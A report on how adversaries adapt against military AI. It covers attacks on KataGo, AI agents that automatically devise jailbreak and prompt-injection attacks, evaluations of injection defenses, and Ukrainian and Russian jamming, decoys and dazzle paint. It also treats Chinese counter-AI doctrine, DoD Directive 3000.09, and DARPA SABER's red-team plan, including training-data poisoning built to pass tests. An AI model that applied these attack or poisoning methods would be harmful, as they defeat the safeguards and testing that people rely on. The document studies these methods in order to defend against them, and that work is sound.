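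Most of a defender's training went into learning Go, not into defense. The nine-round defender used about 6,600 GPU-days more than the version of KataGo it started from, and the separately trained attacker used 1,401, which is about 21 percent of that extra compute, not 5 percent. The vision transformer's attacker used more compute than its victim, because the total includes the original ring attacker. Adapting that attacker took about 409 GPU-days, or 73 percent of what the transformer needed. These attackers still took less compute than the defenses, but not always by the huge margin that the headline percentages suggest.

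Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters tactics those copies would never try, and more games of the same kind won't help much. The attacker won by playing in a part of the game that KataGo had never had to handle. This is the best evidence so far for DARPA's view that the problem of an opponent's surprise is not a shortage of data from a fixed world.

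### How far Go resembles war

The Go attackers had advantages few enemies would have. They could play as many games as they liked against an exact, unchanging copy of the defender. An enemy might manage this with an open-source model or captured equipment, but not with a weapon it has encountered only a few times. The Go attackers also risked nothing by losing a practice game, whereas an insurgent who uses a bomb to test a jammer may be caught.

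A defender in war can also adapt. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still learning to exploit them, but they didn't test any. A human watching KataGo could have seen the ring closing. This is a good reason to keep people involved, provided they have time to look and aren't inclined to trust a program that displays a 99 percent chance of winning.

A Go program is also easier to defend than a weapon on a battlefield. Both players see the whole board, each move comes from a short list of legal ones, and the program was built for an opponent who wants to beat it. A drone's camera sees only part of the scene, and the enemy can put almost anything in front of it. The win rates therefore don't apply to any weapon. The result is still relevant to weapons because very strong average performance, even in a contest against an opponent, did not protect the program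 from a tactic designed for it.

### AI agents that attack and defend

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 "cannot be automated" because each has to fit its target. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the papers and code for 75 image defenses and asked them to break each one. Their best agents broke 75 percent of the exercises from Google's self-study course, which GARD also distributed, but only 21 percent of the defenses with real research code. In a later version that year, a group of agents broke 87 percent of the exercises and 37 percent of the defenses with research code. Models have improved a great deal since then.

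In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote, tested and improved new attack methods without human help, starting with more than 30 methods that people had published. Against a model that screens requests for danger, their best method succeeded up to 80 percent of the time, while no existing method reached 50 percent. Against a large model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method. The agents mostly recombined existing ideas and did much worse without the human methods. The attacks also required the target model's weights, which an enemy may not have for a military model.

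In cybersecurity, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites research suggesting that agents will help attackers more than defenders. One reason, according to *RvB* (2026), is that researchers have mostly built attacking and repairing agents separately. *RvB* proposes running them against each other in repeated rounds.

Several groups have tried to automate the defense. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), software that revised its own defenses after each failure outperformed handwritten ones and kept some of its advantage against adaptive attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) proposes a defense that learns from every attack, on the grounds that attackers keep learning even if the defense doesn't change. This is sensible, but it revives the Defense Science Board's 2016 worry that an enemy could stage misleading attacks to teach the system the wrong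 lesson.

Some new defenses have very good reported results, but those results depend on how strong the attacks in the tests were. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9 percent of the time on one small model and 3.8 percent on another. But the same attacks beat an older defense, MetaSecAlign, only 12.5 and 5 percent of the time, while Nasr and colleagues had beaten it 96 percent of the time. Even with no defense, the attacks worked only about 32 and 14 percent of the time. The two studies used different models and test conditions, but attacks this weak can't show that a defense is strong.

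*AttriGuard* (2026) is more convincing. It held attackers' success rates to 6.6 and 9.8 percent on two models, while the same attackers did far better against several rival defenses. On the one model where the researchers raised the number of tries from 200 to 500, the attackers did no better. However, its designers tested it themselves, as the designers of the 25 broken defenses had done. In October, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) still described existing defenses as "built for known classes of attacks", the same complaint DARPA made in 2019.

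So far, automation seems to favor the attacker, at least against a defense that stays fixed. An agent can tell at once whether an attack worked, and one success is enough, while no number of failed attacks proves that a defense will hold. But the defender can run the same agents before fielding a system, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test for any new defense.

Few experiments let both sides keep adapting. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents rewrote the attacking and defending software for a simulated car on a 60-meter road and a simulated humanoid robot walking three meters. In the car contests, the advantage shifted between the attackers and the defender over eight generations. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers had started to target the new defense, and the defender never fixed some failures.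 Each generation had five attackers and one defender, and the researchers ran each contest only once, so the experiment can't show which side would usually win.

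## 2022 to 2026: how opponents have adapted to drones, guided weapons and machine vision

Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought a much larger contest of this kind, with both sides adapting at once. The evidence is messier than a simulation's because it comes mostly from soldiers, leaked assessments and photographs, and neither army publishes a full record of what failed.

### From radio links to striped trucks

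In late 2022, Russian jammers had little effect on small Ukrainian drones near Donetsk. Euromaidan Press describes the experience of a Ukrainian officer named Shutyi, whose unit flew Chinese-made commercial quadcopters there. One of them scouted and dropped munitions for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, on another part of the front, and lost three quadcopters within two weeks. This shows how suddenly a crew could encounter jamming, but not when jamming arrived, because the unit had moved.

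*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) includes an interview with a Ukrainian officer, call sign Secret, who compares a drone's control signal to a song. He likens the simplest jammer to a louder speaker, but if the listener can still pick out the words, playing another rapper at the same speed works better. Secret's unit also sends false commands. For a time it used one that told a drone to reconnect to its operator, which made the drone disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

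The usual way around a jammer is to change frequency, which forces the other side to cover more channels. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer drowns out the operator's commands roughly when

P_j/d_j² > P_o/d_o²

Here P_j and P_o are the power that the jammer and the operator put into the channel in use, and d_j and d_o are their distances from the drone. Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter sends a drone toward a 10-watt jammer 10 km away. If the jammer's crew know the channel, they cut the link when the drone is 7.6 km from them. If they must spread the power over 10 channels, the drone gets within 5 km before losing its link, and with 100 channels it gets within 2.4 km. Hills and better antennas would change these numbers. Changing frequency lets the drone get much closer, but it still loses its link before it reaches a target beside the jammer.

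Radio jamming doesn't work on a drone controlled through a cable. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) credits Russia with the first fiber-optic FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The drone unwinds a thin glass fiber as it flies, and the fiber carries the video and commands. Wire-guided weapons were already old, as were the command wires used to set off bombs in Iraq, but the defenders' jammers were all designed on the assumption that a drone needs a radio link.

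CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* reports that use of fiber-optic drones surged in autumn 2024, particularly in Russia's Kursk region. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* describes how Ukraine was behind at first. Ukraine has since caught up, and the Atlantic Council reports that one Ukrainian unit has a model with a range of about 40 km. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fiber-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

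Defenders against fiber-optic drones have had to find the drone or its cable instead of its signal. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming* describes Ukrainian troops searching with infrared sensors and microphones. Chapple, in *'Smart Barbed Wire'*, describes a fence-like Ukrainian device that snags and cuts the cables. Soldiers also put up physical barriers and, as a last resort, fire shotguns. None of these methods works nearly as well as jamming once did, and the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes current methods as not very successful.

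However, adding a cable to a Russian Molniya drone would reduce its range and the size of its warhead, according to Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov, whom the Institute for the Study of War cites. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv said that the Russians facing it still flew mostly radio-controlled FPV drones because they lacked operators trained to fly the cable-guided ones.

Onboard software can also guide a drone over the last stretch after a jammer cuts the link. At 100 km per hour, the final 2.4 km in the example takes about a minute and a half, and the software only has to follow a target that the pilot has already chosen. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine has used the Hornet, a US-made drone with a reported cost of $6,000, since spring 2026. An operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Ukraine has used such drones against trucks up to 200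 km behind the front.

It is unclear how much the software decides. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets with no human involved, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed innovation program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) says that remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield.

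The response to machine vision came within months of the Hornet. In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian trucks with bold white patterns over most of their surface, including the wheels. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra stripes and leaflike swirls. Todd Humphreys, who studies AI and navigation at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. The paint looks improvised, unlike the stickers in the stop sign experiment, which researchers had calculated to fool a particular network. A striped truck may simply be unlike any the software has seen.

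Suppose the software flags an object when its confidence passes a threshold, and stripes keep most military trucks below it. Engineers can lower the threshold, but the software will then also flag more of the civilian trucks on the same roads. If 50 striped military trucks and 1,000 civilian trucks pass in a day, a lower threshold that raises detection of the striped trucks from 20 to 80 percent and false alarms on civilian trucks from 1 to 5 percent would flag 30 more military trucks and 40 more civilian ones. Some failure to generalize is therefore deliberate in a weapon. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy made a similar point to RFE/RL, saying that an algorithm trained on military buses should not learn to detect school buses.

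Newdick thinks it is not yet clear whether the paint works. Stripes may do little against infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, and they make a truck far easier for a person watching the video to spot. Engineers could also train a drone to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

### Guided shells that stopped hitting

The best numbers on how quickly an advantage can disappear come from satellite navigation. In April 2023 the Kyiv Post estimated that the Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, could reach 50 km and land within 4 meters of its target.

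A receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. Noise jamming drowns out the signals. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver calculates the wrong position with no sign of an error. A timing error of one microsecond makes a satellite seem 300 meters nearer or farther, which is 75 times the shell's claimed margin of error.

The Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, reports that Ukraine assessed nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that 55 percent hit their targets in January 2023. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal reports that the rate fell below 10 percent over a period of months, and that Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. That drop raised the number of shells a crew needed for each hit from about two to more than ten.

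These numbers are not fully independent, because both newspapers relied on confidential Ukrainian reports that The Washington Post had revealed first (The Japan Times, 2024). Ukraine also wanted better weapons from its allies, which gave it a reason to stress the failures. But according to the reports, the shells performed well at first and got worse as Russian forces adapted, and an army short of ammunition would be unlikely to give up an accurate shell just to support a request for better weapons.

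The 55 percent figure was presumably a fair estimate of how well the shell worked against the jamming used in January 2023. Firing more shells that month would have made the estimate more precise but no better as a forecast for August. This example illustrates DARPA's argument about a changing world, although the shell contained no machine learning.

Jamming affects some satellite-guided weapons more than others. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, says that jamming had made these American guided bombs less accurate but had not stopped them from working. A receiver can sometimes detect a jammer's direction, block signals from that side and use satellites elsewhere in the sky. The opponent's obvious next step is to place several jammers around the target.

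### How long an advantage lasts

The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary." Nobody has a good average for how long an advantage lasts, and individual cases differ enormously.

| Advantage | Rough duration | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones flying with little jamming | Six months for one drone near Donetsk | One officer's account of one part of the front |
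| Accurate Excalibur shells | Probably less than eight months after January 2023 | Leaked figures from one side |
| Russia's lead in fiber-optic drones | Perhaps a year from autumn 2024 | No agreed date when Ukraine caught up |
| Fiber-optic drones' immunity to jamming | Two years and continuing | Other defenses stop some of them |
| The first pattern of truck paint | Unknown; a second pattern appeared within days | Nobody has shown that the first one worked |

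The fiber-optic drone has stayed effective longest because defenders cannot jam a cable by changing the settings on their equipment. They need new equipment along the whole front. By contrast, a single software update can make a false command useless. To estimate how soon an enemy will respond, engineers should probably ask what the enemy would have to change rather than rely on an average for the whole war.

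Russia's long-range drones fly too far to be controlled by cable, so Ukrainian jammers still work against many of them. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up a new jamming system. The drones had started to fly around it. The longer route uses more fuel and reduces the drones' effective range, so the unit gained something even after the Russians adapted.

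### Tires, painted bombers and decoys

In August 2023, satellite images showed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tires over its wings and the top of its fuselage. The evidence that the tires fooled AI is weaker than retellings suggest, although the case has become a standard example.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tires were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures. Around that time, Ukraine had received or built several missiles with infrared imaging seekers. Others thought the tires were there to protect the aircraft from exploding drones, and their placement on the wings and fuselage fits either explanation.

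The War Zone's headline says the US military confirmed that Russia put tires on its aircraft to confuse image-matching missile seekers. The source was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore called tires on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer vision models handle badly. Moore did not mention Russia in that passage or say why anyone had put the tires there. The remark supports the claim that tires can confuse a model, though without test data, but it does not establish Russia's purpose.

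| Case | What photographs show | What analysts infer | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires on bombers | Tires on the wings and fuselage from August 2023 | Russia wanted to confuse image-matching missiles, or to shield the aircraft | An American official's general remark about computer vision |
| Bomber shapes painted on the ground | Silhouettes beside real Tu-95s | Russia wanted missiles to hit concrete | None published |
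| Striped trucks | Two patterns, from late May 2026 | Russia wanted to hide the trucks from AI | Expert opinion about how classifiers behave |

The inference about the trucks is the strongest of these. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint from France 24, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse drones' guidance systems. Such bloggers often have contacts in the Russian army, though they don't speak for it, and it is hard to think of another reason to make a truck so visible.

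Decoys can work even when the defenders know about them. *Russian Drone Warfare* describes cheap Russian drones that fly alongside armed ones and make Ukraine use up costly air defenses. Suppose 50 armed drones arrive with 50 decoys that look the same on radar, and the defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss. If they choose targets at random, they stop about 30 armed drones, and about 20 get through. Without the decoys, they would have stopped all 50. Knowing the exact number of decoys would not help the defenders, because the decoys exploit the limited number of interceptors rather than a mistaken assumption.

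Controlling drones by fiber-optic cable to avoid jamming has also made some deception harder. The U.S. Army says the cable carries clearer video than a radio link, so pilots can more easily recognize an inflatable vehicle as a fake. As sensors improve, decoys in general have to be more convincing. General David Allvin, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that the Air Force was studying how to imitate an aircraft's signals and daily routine.

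### What Chinese and Russian writers propose

Chinese military writers discuss attacks on an enemy's AI quite openly. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) summarizes a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, which divides "counter-AI" operations by their target:

- Data: feed the enemy junk or corrupted examples, and use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the heat, radar signature or even engine vibration of another.
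- Algorithms: use crafted inputs and unexpected maneuvers that a model handles badly.
- Computing power: bomb or hack data centers and links, or flood the area with signals so that processing them ties up the enemy's computers.

The newspaper recommends attacking all of these at once. The first two closely match the data poisoning and evasion attacks that American researchers had studied. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists adversarial attacks and hidden backdoors.

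Defense One also describes an exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia. The Red commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys. Firing revealed the positions of Blue's guns, and the umpires ruled that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units. The account comes largely from the winning commander, and nobody fired at real guns, so it is better evidence of what the Chinese army wants its officers to practice than of how well the deception would work.

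The same literature often expresses concern about China's own systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, reviews 59 Chinese-language articles, which warn that adversarial examples can deceive neural networks, that an enemy could contaminate training data, and that camouflage and false targets could fool Chinese sensors. China also has little combat data because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. Breaking Defense (2021) reports that Chinese officers call data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of America's plan to link its forces through one network. Yet none of the 350 unclassified Chinese contracts in the study it describes focused on secure datasets or resilient networks. In April 2025, PLA Daily proposed putting deception into war games so that commanders learn when to overrule the machine.

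Published studies of Russian thinking focus more on command systems than on models. Chatham House (2021) found that Russia prioritizes AI that can help disable an enemy's command, control and communications. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* says that Russian public statements present military AI mainly as a tool that sorts data for a human decision. Cutting a communications link would stop any AI that depends on it, but it would not make a model misread a picture. The striped trucks are more direct evidence of attempts to do that.

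American writers have proposed similar attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' AI. It does not report an actual operation, but designers in any of these countries now have written warning that an opponent may try one.

### Should the machine adapt, or its users?

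Everyone in this debate agrees that a model will fail if it isn't updated, but they disagree about who should update it. The SAIL-ON researchers wanted an agent to notice a change and adjust in real time, without waiting for its developers. Many people who run AI for armed forces instead want users to collect new examples and send out a new model within days.

At the CSIS event, Moore argued that soldiers should be able to label new images and retrain a model themselves, without engineers. If a model takes six months to learn about tires on enemy planes, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Central Command had invited companies to supply software for this, received about 100 entries and chose five for a trial. The companies could not talk to the soldiers using their products during the trial. Moore called the idea a hypothesis that might turn out wrong.

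Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine, said that models there need to change every week because "Russian tactics are changing every week". Allen added that developers of self-driving cars have an easier job because stop signs will still be red next week. If an enemy changes its appearance every seven days and an update takes two days, the model is out of date about 29 percent of the time. If an update takes longer than seven days, it is already out of date when it is ready.

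People have done nearly all of the documented adapting in Ukraine, which is the best evidence for relying on them. Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, test countermeasures and pass on what works to other units. Humphreys said that a human can easily see through the dazzle paint that defeats the classifier, but that the classifier would need thousands of new images to do so, "after which the paint scheme could be changed". Collecting that many photographs of a new pattern may take more than a week, unless engineers paint the stripes onto digital models of trucks.

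The case for letting a machine adapt on its own is strongest where people can't reach it. A drone 200 km behind the front may have no link to its operator and so no way to receive an update during the flight. Published evidence that machines can adapt well still comes mainly from simulations. HYDRA, the Navy researchers' agent, could work out a missile's new range in just over a minute, but its false alarms in ordinary battles would be hard to accept in a weapon.

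An agent that plays Monopoly can keep using what it learns, but an attack drone destroys itself the first time it succeeds. Whatever it learned is lost unless it sends the data back, and then a person or another computer has to decide what the other drones should learn from it. A jammer on the ground doesn't destroy itself when it succeeds, so it is a better candidate for learning in the field.

The most serious objection to machines that adapt is that the enemy can supply the evidence they learn from. Some Russian drones are already vulnerable to a crude version of this. When a jammer cuts their link, they automatically turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's soldiers switch the jammer on until the drone turns back, then off so that it comes forward again, and can keep it circling this way until it runs out of fuel. The drone doesn't learn, and its rule is sensible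 against accidental interference, but the soldiers can steer it because they control the signal loss that triggers the rule.

A drone that really learned would be vulnerable to more lasting damage. Suppose Ukrainian drones learned to treat stripes as proof of a military truck, as Newdick suggests they could. Russian troops would need only a few hundred cans of paint to teach the drones this. They could then paint stripes on wrecks and wooden dummies to draw attacks away, or on civilian trucks to cause a massacre that Ukraine would have to explain. The drones would report high confidence in each misidentification.

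Having people approve each update would stop some of this, since an analyst looking at the pictures may notice that a truck has no wheels, but it would also slow updates down. A reasonable compromise is to let the machine make temporary, cautious changes during a mission, such as taking a wider route or handing control back to a person, and to require human approval for anything that changes what it will attack next time. Even a cautious response can hurt the mission if the enemy can trigger it at will, as with the circling drones.

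People can also mislabel the data. Some of the Chinese experts in CSET's study argue that deception and the confusion of combat make it hard to label battlefield data credibly. After Kosovo, NATO's analysts could not confirm a third of the reported hits even after months of work, and analysts labeling data for a weekly update would have only a few days.

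## 2023 to 2026: how the requirement is written into rules and tests

US policy has required autonomous weapons to cope with an adapting enemy since November 2012, about a year before the first paper on adversarial examples. The requirement is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy whose first version Scharre's team wrote. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed services and defense agencies, but it binds contractors only through their contracts, and the Pentagon's leaders can change it.

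The Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline passed on September 3. As of early December, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had finished, and the 2023 text was the latest known version.

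### An old clause with softer wording

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and tactics "will ensure" that these weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The department's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), describes the enemy more fully but requires less certainty that the weapons will do so.

| Text | How sure the Pentagon must be | The opponent |
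|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive, policy section | Measures "will ensure" that the weapon works | "adaptive adversaries" |
| 2023 directive, policy section | Measures "will provide sufficient confidence" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| 2023 directive, testing section | Tests are there "to ensure" that it works | "adaptive adversaries" |

In a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) called the new policy wording "a softer requirement". That sentence is softer, but the directive's testing section still uses "ensure", so the change is smaller than it looks. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, also found that the revision did not radically change the policy. "Sufficient confidence" is arguably more accurate than "ensure", because no test can ensure anything about what an enemy will think of next. But the directive doesn't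 specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The wording on countermeasures directs testers toward what an enemy could really do, but testers can also cite it to skip anything that seems far-fetched. A sensible tester might well have ruled out the cardboard box before the Marines tried it.

The directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, next to coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This resembles SAIL-ON's definition of novelty, which also grouped hostile and innocent causes. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against something the commander did not mean to attack. A drone strike on a school bus painted to look like a military truck clearly counts. A drone that ignores a striped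 truck has attacked nothing, so this failure matters only if the mission suffers. The directive is therefore stricter about unintended engagements than about missed targets.

It also doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. The robot that the Marines fooled would not be covered unless it were armed, and neither would software that only flags targets for an analyst. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

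Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks and weapons that only engage targets a person has selected. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons. In an urgent case the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing rules. The services would still have to test the weapon against an adaptive adversary, but the three officials would no longer have to check that the services had done so.

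### Rules for software that keeps changing

The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. For weapons that need senior approval, the approving officials must verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the AI fast enough to correct unintended behavior. After the first operational tests, every software change requires further testing, automated where feasible, to check that critical safety features still work.

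A weapon may also need a new senior review if the countermeasures its designers expect from the enemy change substantially. This rule comes closest to treating the enemy's adaptation as a change in the weapon's requirements. It could also be very slow. If retraining and retesting a model take three days and a new approval takes 60, an enemy who changes camouflage every two weeks will always be ahead of the approvals. The rule applies only when the change falls outside what officials have already approved, so a sensible program office would ask them to approve a wide range of countermeasures at the start.

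These rules suit software that people retrain between missions, but they are harder to apply to an agent like HYDRA, which rewrites its own model of enemy missiles after a battle. The directive lets the Pentagon's test office demand extra tests for each new "operating state" of a weapon, and nobody can run those tests while the aircraft is in the air. Testers would have to approve limits on how the agent may change itself, and then try to push it past them.

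### What a pass is worth

Suppose an enemy could try 1,000 countermeasures against a weapon and ten of them would work. If testers pick 30 at random, they have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one that works, so the weapon passes roughly three times out of four. An enemy who tries 300 during a war has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it everywhere.

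Repeating the same tests only makes the score more precise, as with the detector that failed in smoke. If the list of tests is fixed, contractors will also train their software to pass them.

The list of 1,000 contains only countermeasures that somebody has already imagined, and no sampling method gives the probability that an enemy will invent one that isn't on it.

A red team tests a system better than a fixed list of attacks does because it can watch one attempt fail and choose the next accordingly. Testers can then report how much time, money and access the first successful attack took. A result such as "three people, two days and $500 of paint" is more useful to a commander than a 95 percent pass rate, because the commander can compare it with what the enemy has. If the red team never succeeds, the evidence is weaker, since it shows only that people with that much skill and time did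 not find a way in.

Other useful measurements don't depend on guessing the countermeasure at all:

- When an attack succeeds, does the weapon carry on, or does it stop and ask its operator, as the directive requires when it can't keep to the commander's limits?
- How long do engineers need to find the cause and field a fix?
- Does the fix open a new gap, as happened with some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke?

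SAIL-ON's method of hiding changes from the builders would fit here as well, if the testers were also free to study the weapon first.

Testing has to continue after fielding, and the directive requires the services to monitor for changes that call for more of it. Monitoring can miss decoys that work, because a strike on one is recorded as a success. An army could partly close this gap by having its own soldiers set out new decoys from time to time and counting how many of the decoys its weapons hit.

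### SABER's red team

When DARPA launched SABER in March 2025, its program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said the Pentagon had no well-developed way to do this sort of testing on the AI already in its battlefield systems. His main concern, in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), was that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

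DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper limit on the damage attacks can do in the field. Laboratory researchers usually have the model's weights and complete control of its input. Neither is available in the field, and DARPA called it an open question whether attacks would do as much damage there. SABER is meant to measure the difference between laboratory and field results.

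A government team plays the enemy and can use four main kinds of method. Contractors supply it with attack tools, another contractor combines the tools into one kit, and outside research groups provide the vehicles that the team attacks.

| Method | Example based on DARPA's call |
|---|---|
| Physical | Print a misleading pattern on material that resists glare, so that it still works in sunlight |
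| Adversarial AI | Calculate the pattern that will do most harm to the model |
| Cyber | Break into a computer to steal the model's weights or alter its training data |
| Electronic warfare | Transmit signals that subtly change what the sensors record |

The methods are meant to work together. A team might steal the weights, use them to calculate a pattern, print it, and leave it beside the road. DARPA also describes poisoning the training data so that a model does badly in one environment while "still performing well on test ranges". A weapon damaged this way would pass its tests because the attacker designed the damage not to show up in them.

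The threat model is much stricter than the one in the stop sign experiment. The red team gets no passwords, weights or hidden access in advance, and must obtain anything it needs itself. It may hack a vehicle to corrupt the AI that steers it, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would not test the AI.

DARPA planned two exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strike. The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser), while the drones will probably have only cameras and thermal sensors. The drones may well be easier to fool, because they would have fewer sensors to check against each other.

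Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long experiments. The first experiment uses only existing methods and sets a baseline. DARPA then wants the red team's score to be 10 percent above the baseline by month three, 20 percent by month six and 40 percent by month nine. The score is

ARTE = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the attack's time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and each θ is a weight that says how much that factor matters.

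Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 km per hour slows to 16, so P is 0.8. The attack takes half the maximum time and costs a fifth of the maximum, so T is 0.5 and C is 0.2. If each weight is one third, the score is 1/0.5, or 2. If the team then cuts T to 0.2 and C to 0.07, the score rises to 2.8, which meets the 40 percent target even though the vehicle still averages 16 km per hour.

This is partly deliberate, since a cheap, quick attack is more dangerous than an expensive one that does the same damage. But with equal weights, doing nothing would score 3, because P would be 1 and the time and cost would be zero. The formula makes sense only if damage is weighted much more heavily than time and cost. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first attack scores 1.41 and doing nothing scores 1.25. DARPA left the weights and scales to be set for each exercise, so a reported 40 percent improvement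 can't be interpreted without knowing them.

Another limit is that the exercises concentrate on models that interpret sensor data, so they largely exclude language models that read captured documents. The red team also has nine months to improve its attacks, while the call asks the vehicles' developers only to provide the vehicles and support the experiments. The exercises could therefore show how quickly an attacker improves against a system that doesn't change, but little about how quickly the defenders could catch up.

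DARPA expected to sign several contracts for attack tools and one for the combined kit. Its program page, *SABER*, names no contractors and gives no results. Bids were due in May 2025, and the program runs for 24 months. If work began that autumn, the first exercise would have ended around autumn 2026 and the second would finish in summer 2027. DARPA expected some of the work to be secret, so the most interesting numbers may never be published.

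### The case for doubting the threat

DARPA says on its website that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, had questioned in 2022 whether such attacks were feasible.

The doubt is reasonable for attacks that must be calculated, because an enemy would rarely have the model's weights or control the camera's angle. The striped Russian trucks are not evidence against it, since they appeared a year after DARPA announced SABER and nobody has shown that the paint works.

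The hardest step, stealing the model's weights, has to succeed only once, so the difficulty is easy to overstate. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, an enemy who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting the weights. The enemy can then design patterns to fool the model until the army replaces it, and some of those patterns may also work on the new one.

The better reply to the skeptics is that an enemy may not need inside knowledge of a system to fool it. The Serbs who built dummy tanks knew nothing about how NATO's sensors worked inside, and the Marines with a cardboard box had no access to the detector's weights. A decoy has to resemble the thing it imitates, and the builder can check that by looking at it, perhaps through a thermal camera. Armies showed long before machine learning that opponents can fool military sensors in the field.

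The skeptics are probably right that the laboratory literature exaggerates one kind of danger, but that doesn't make military AI safe from deception. A test program that spends most of its money on calculated patterns and little on tarpaulins, paint and heated dummies would be preparing for the less likely enemy. SABER's rules allow the cheap methods, because they cover any physical change to the surroundings that makes the AI go wrong, and the formula gives cheaper methods a better score. But the call is for specialized technology, and the baseline experiment would be more informative if it included a few soldiers trying to fool the AI with materials from a hardware store.

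Unlike SAIL-ON's announcement, SABER's page distinguishes natural changes in the data, such as those caused by a shifting environment, from input controlled by an opponent. It says that a lot of work has gone into the natural changes.

### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum that tells the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS points out that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The reviews could be useful if officials add what the enemy has learned since the last one, but officials could also use them to drop tests that slow adoption.

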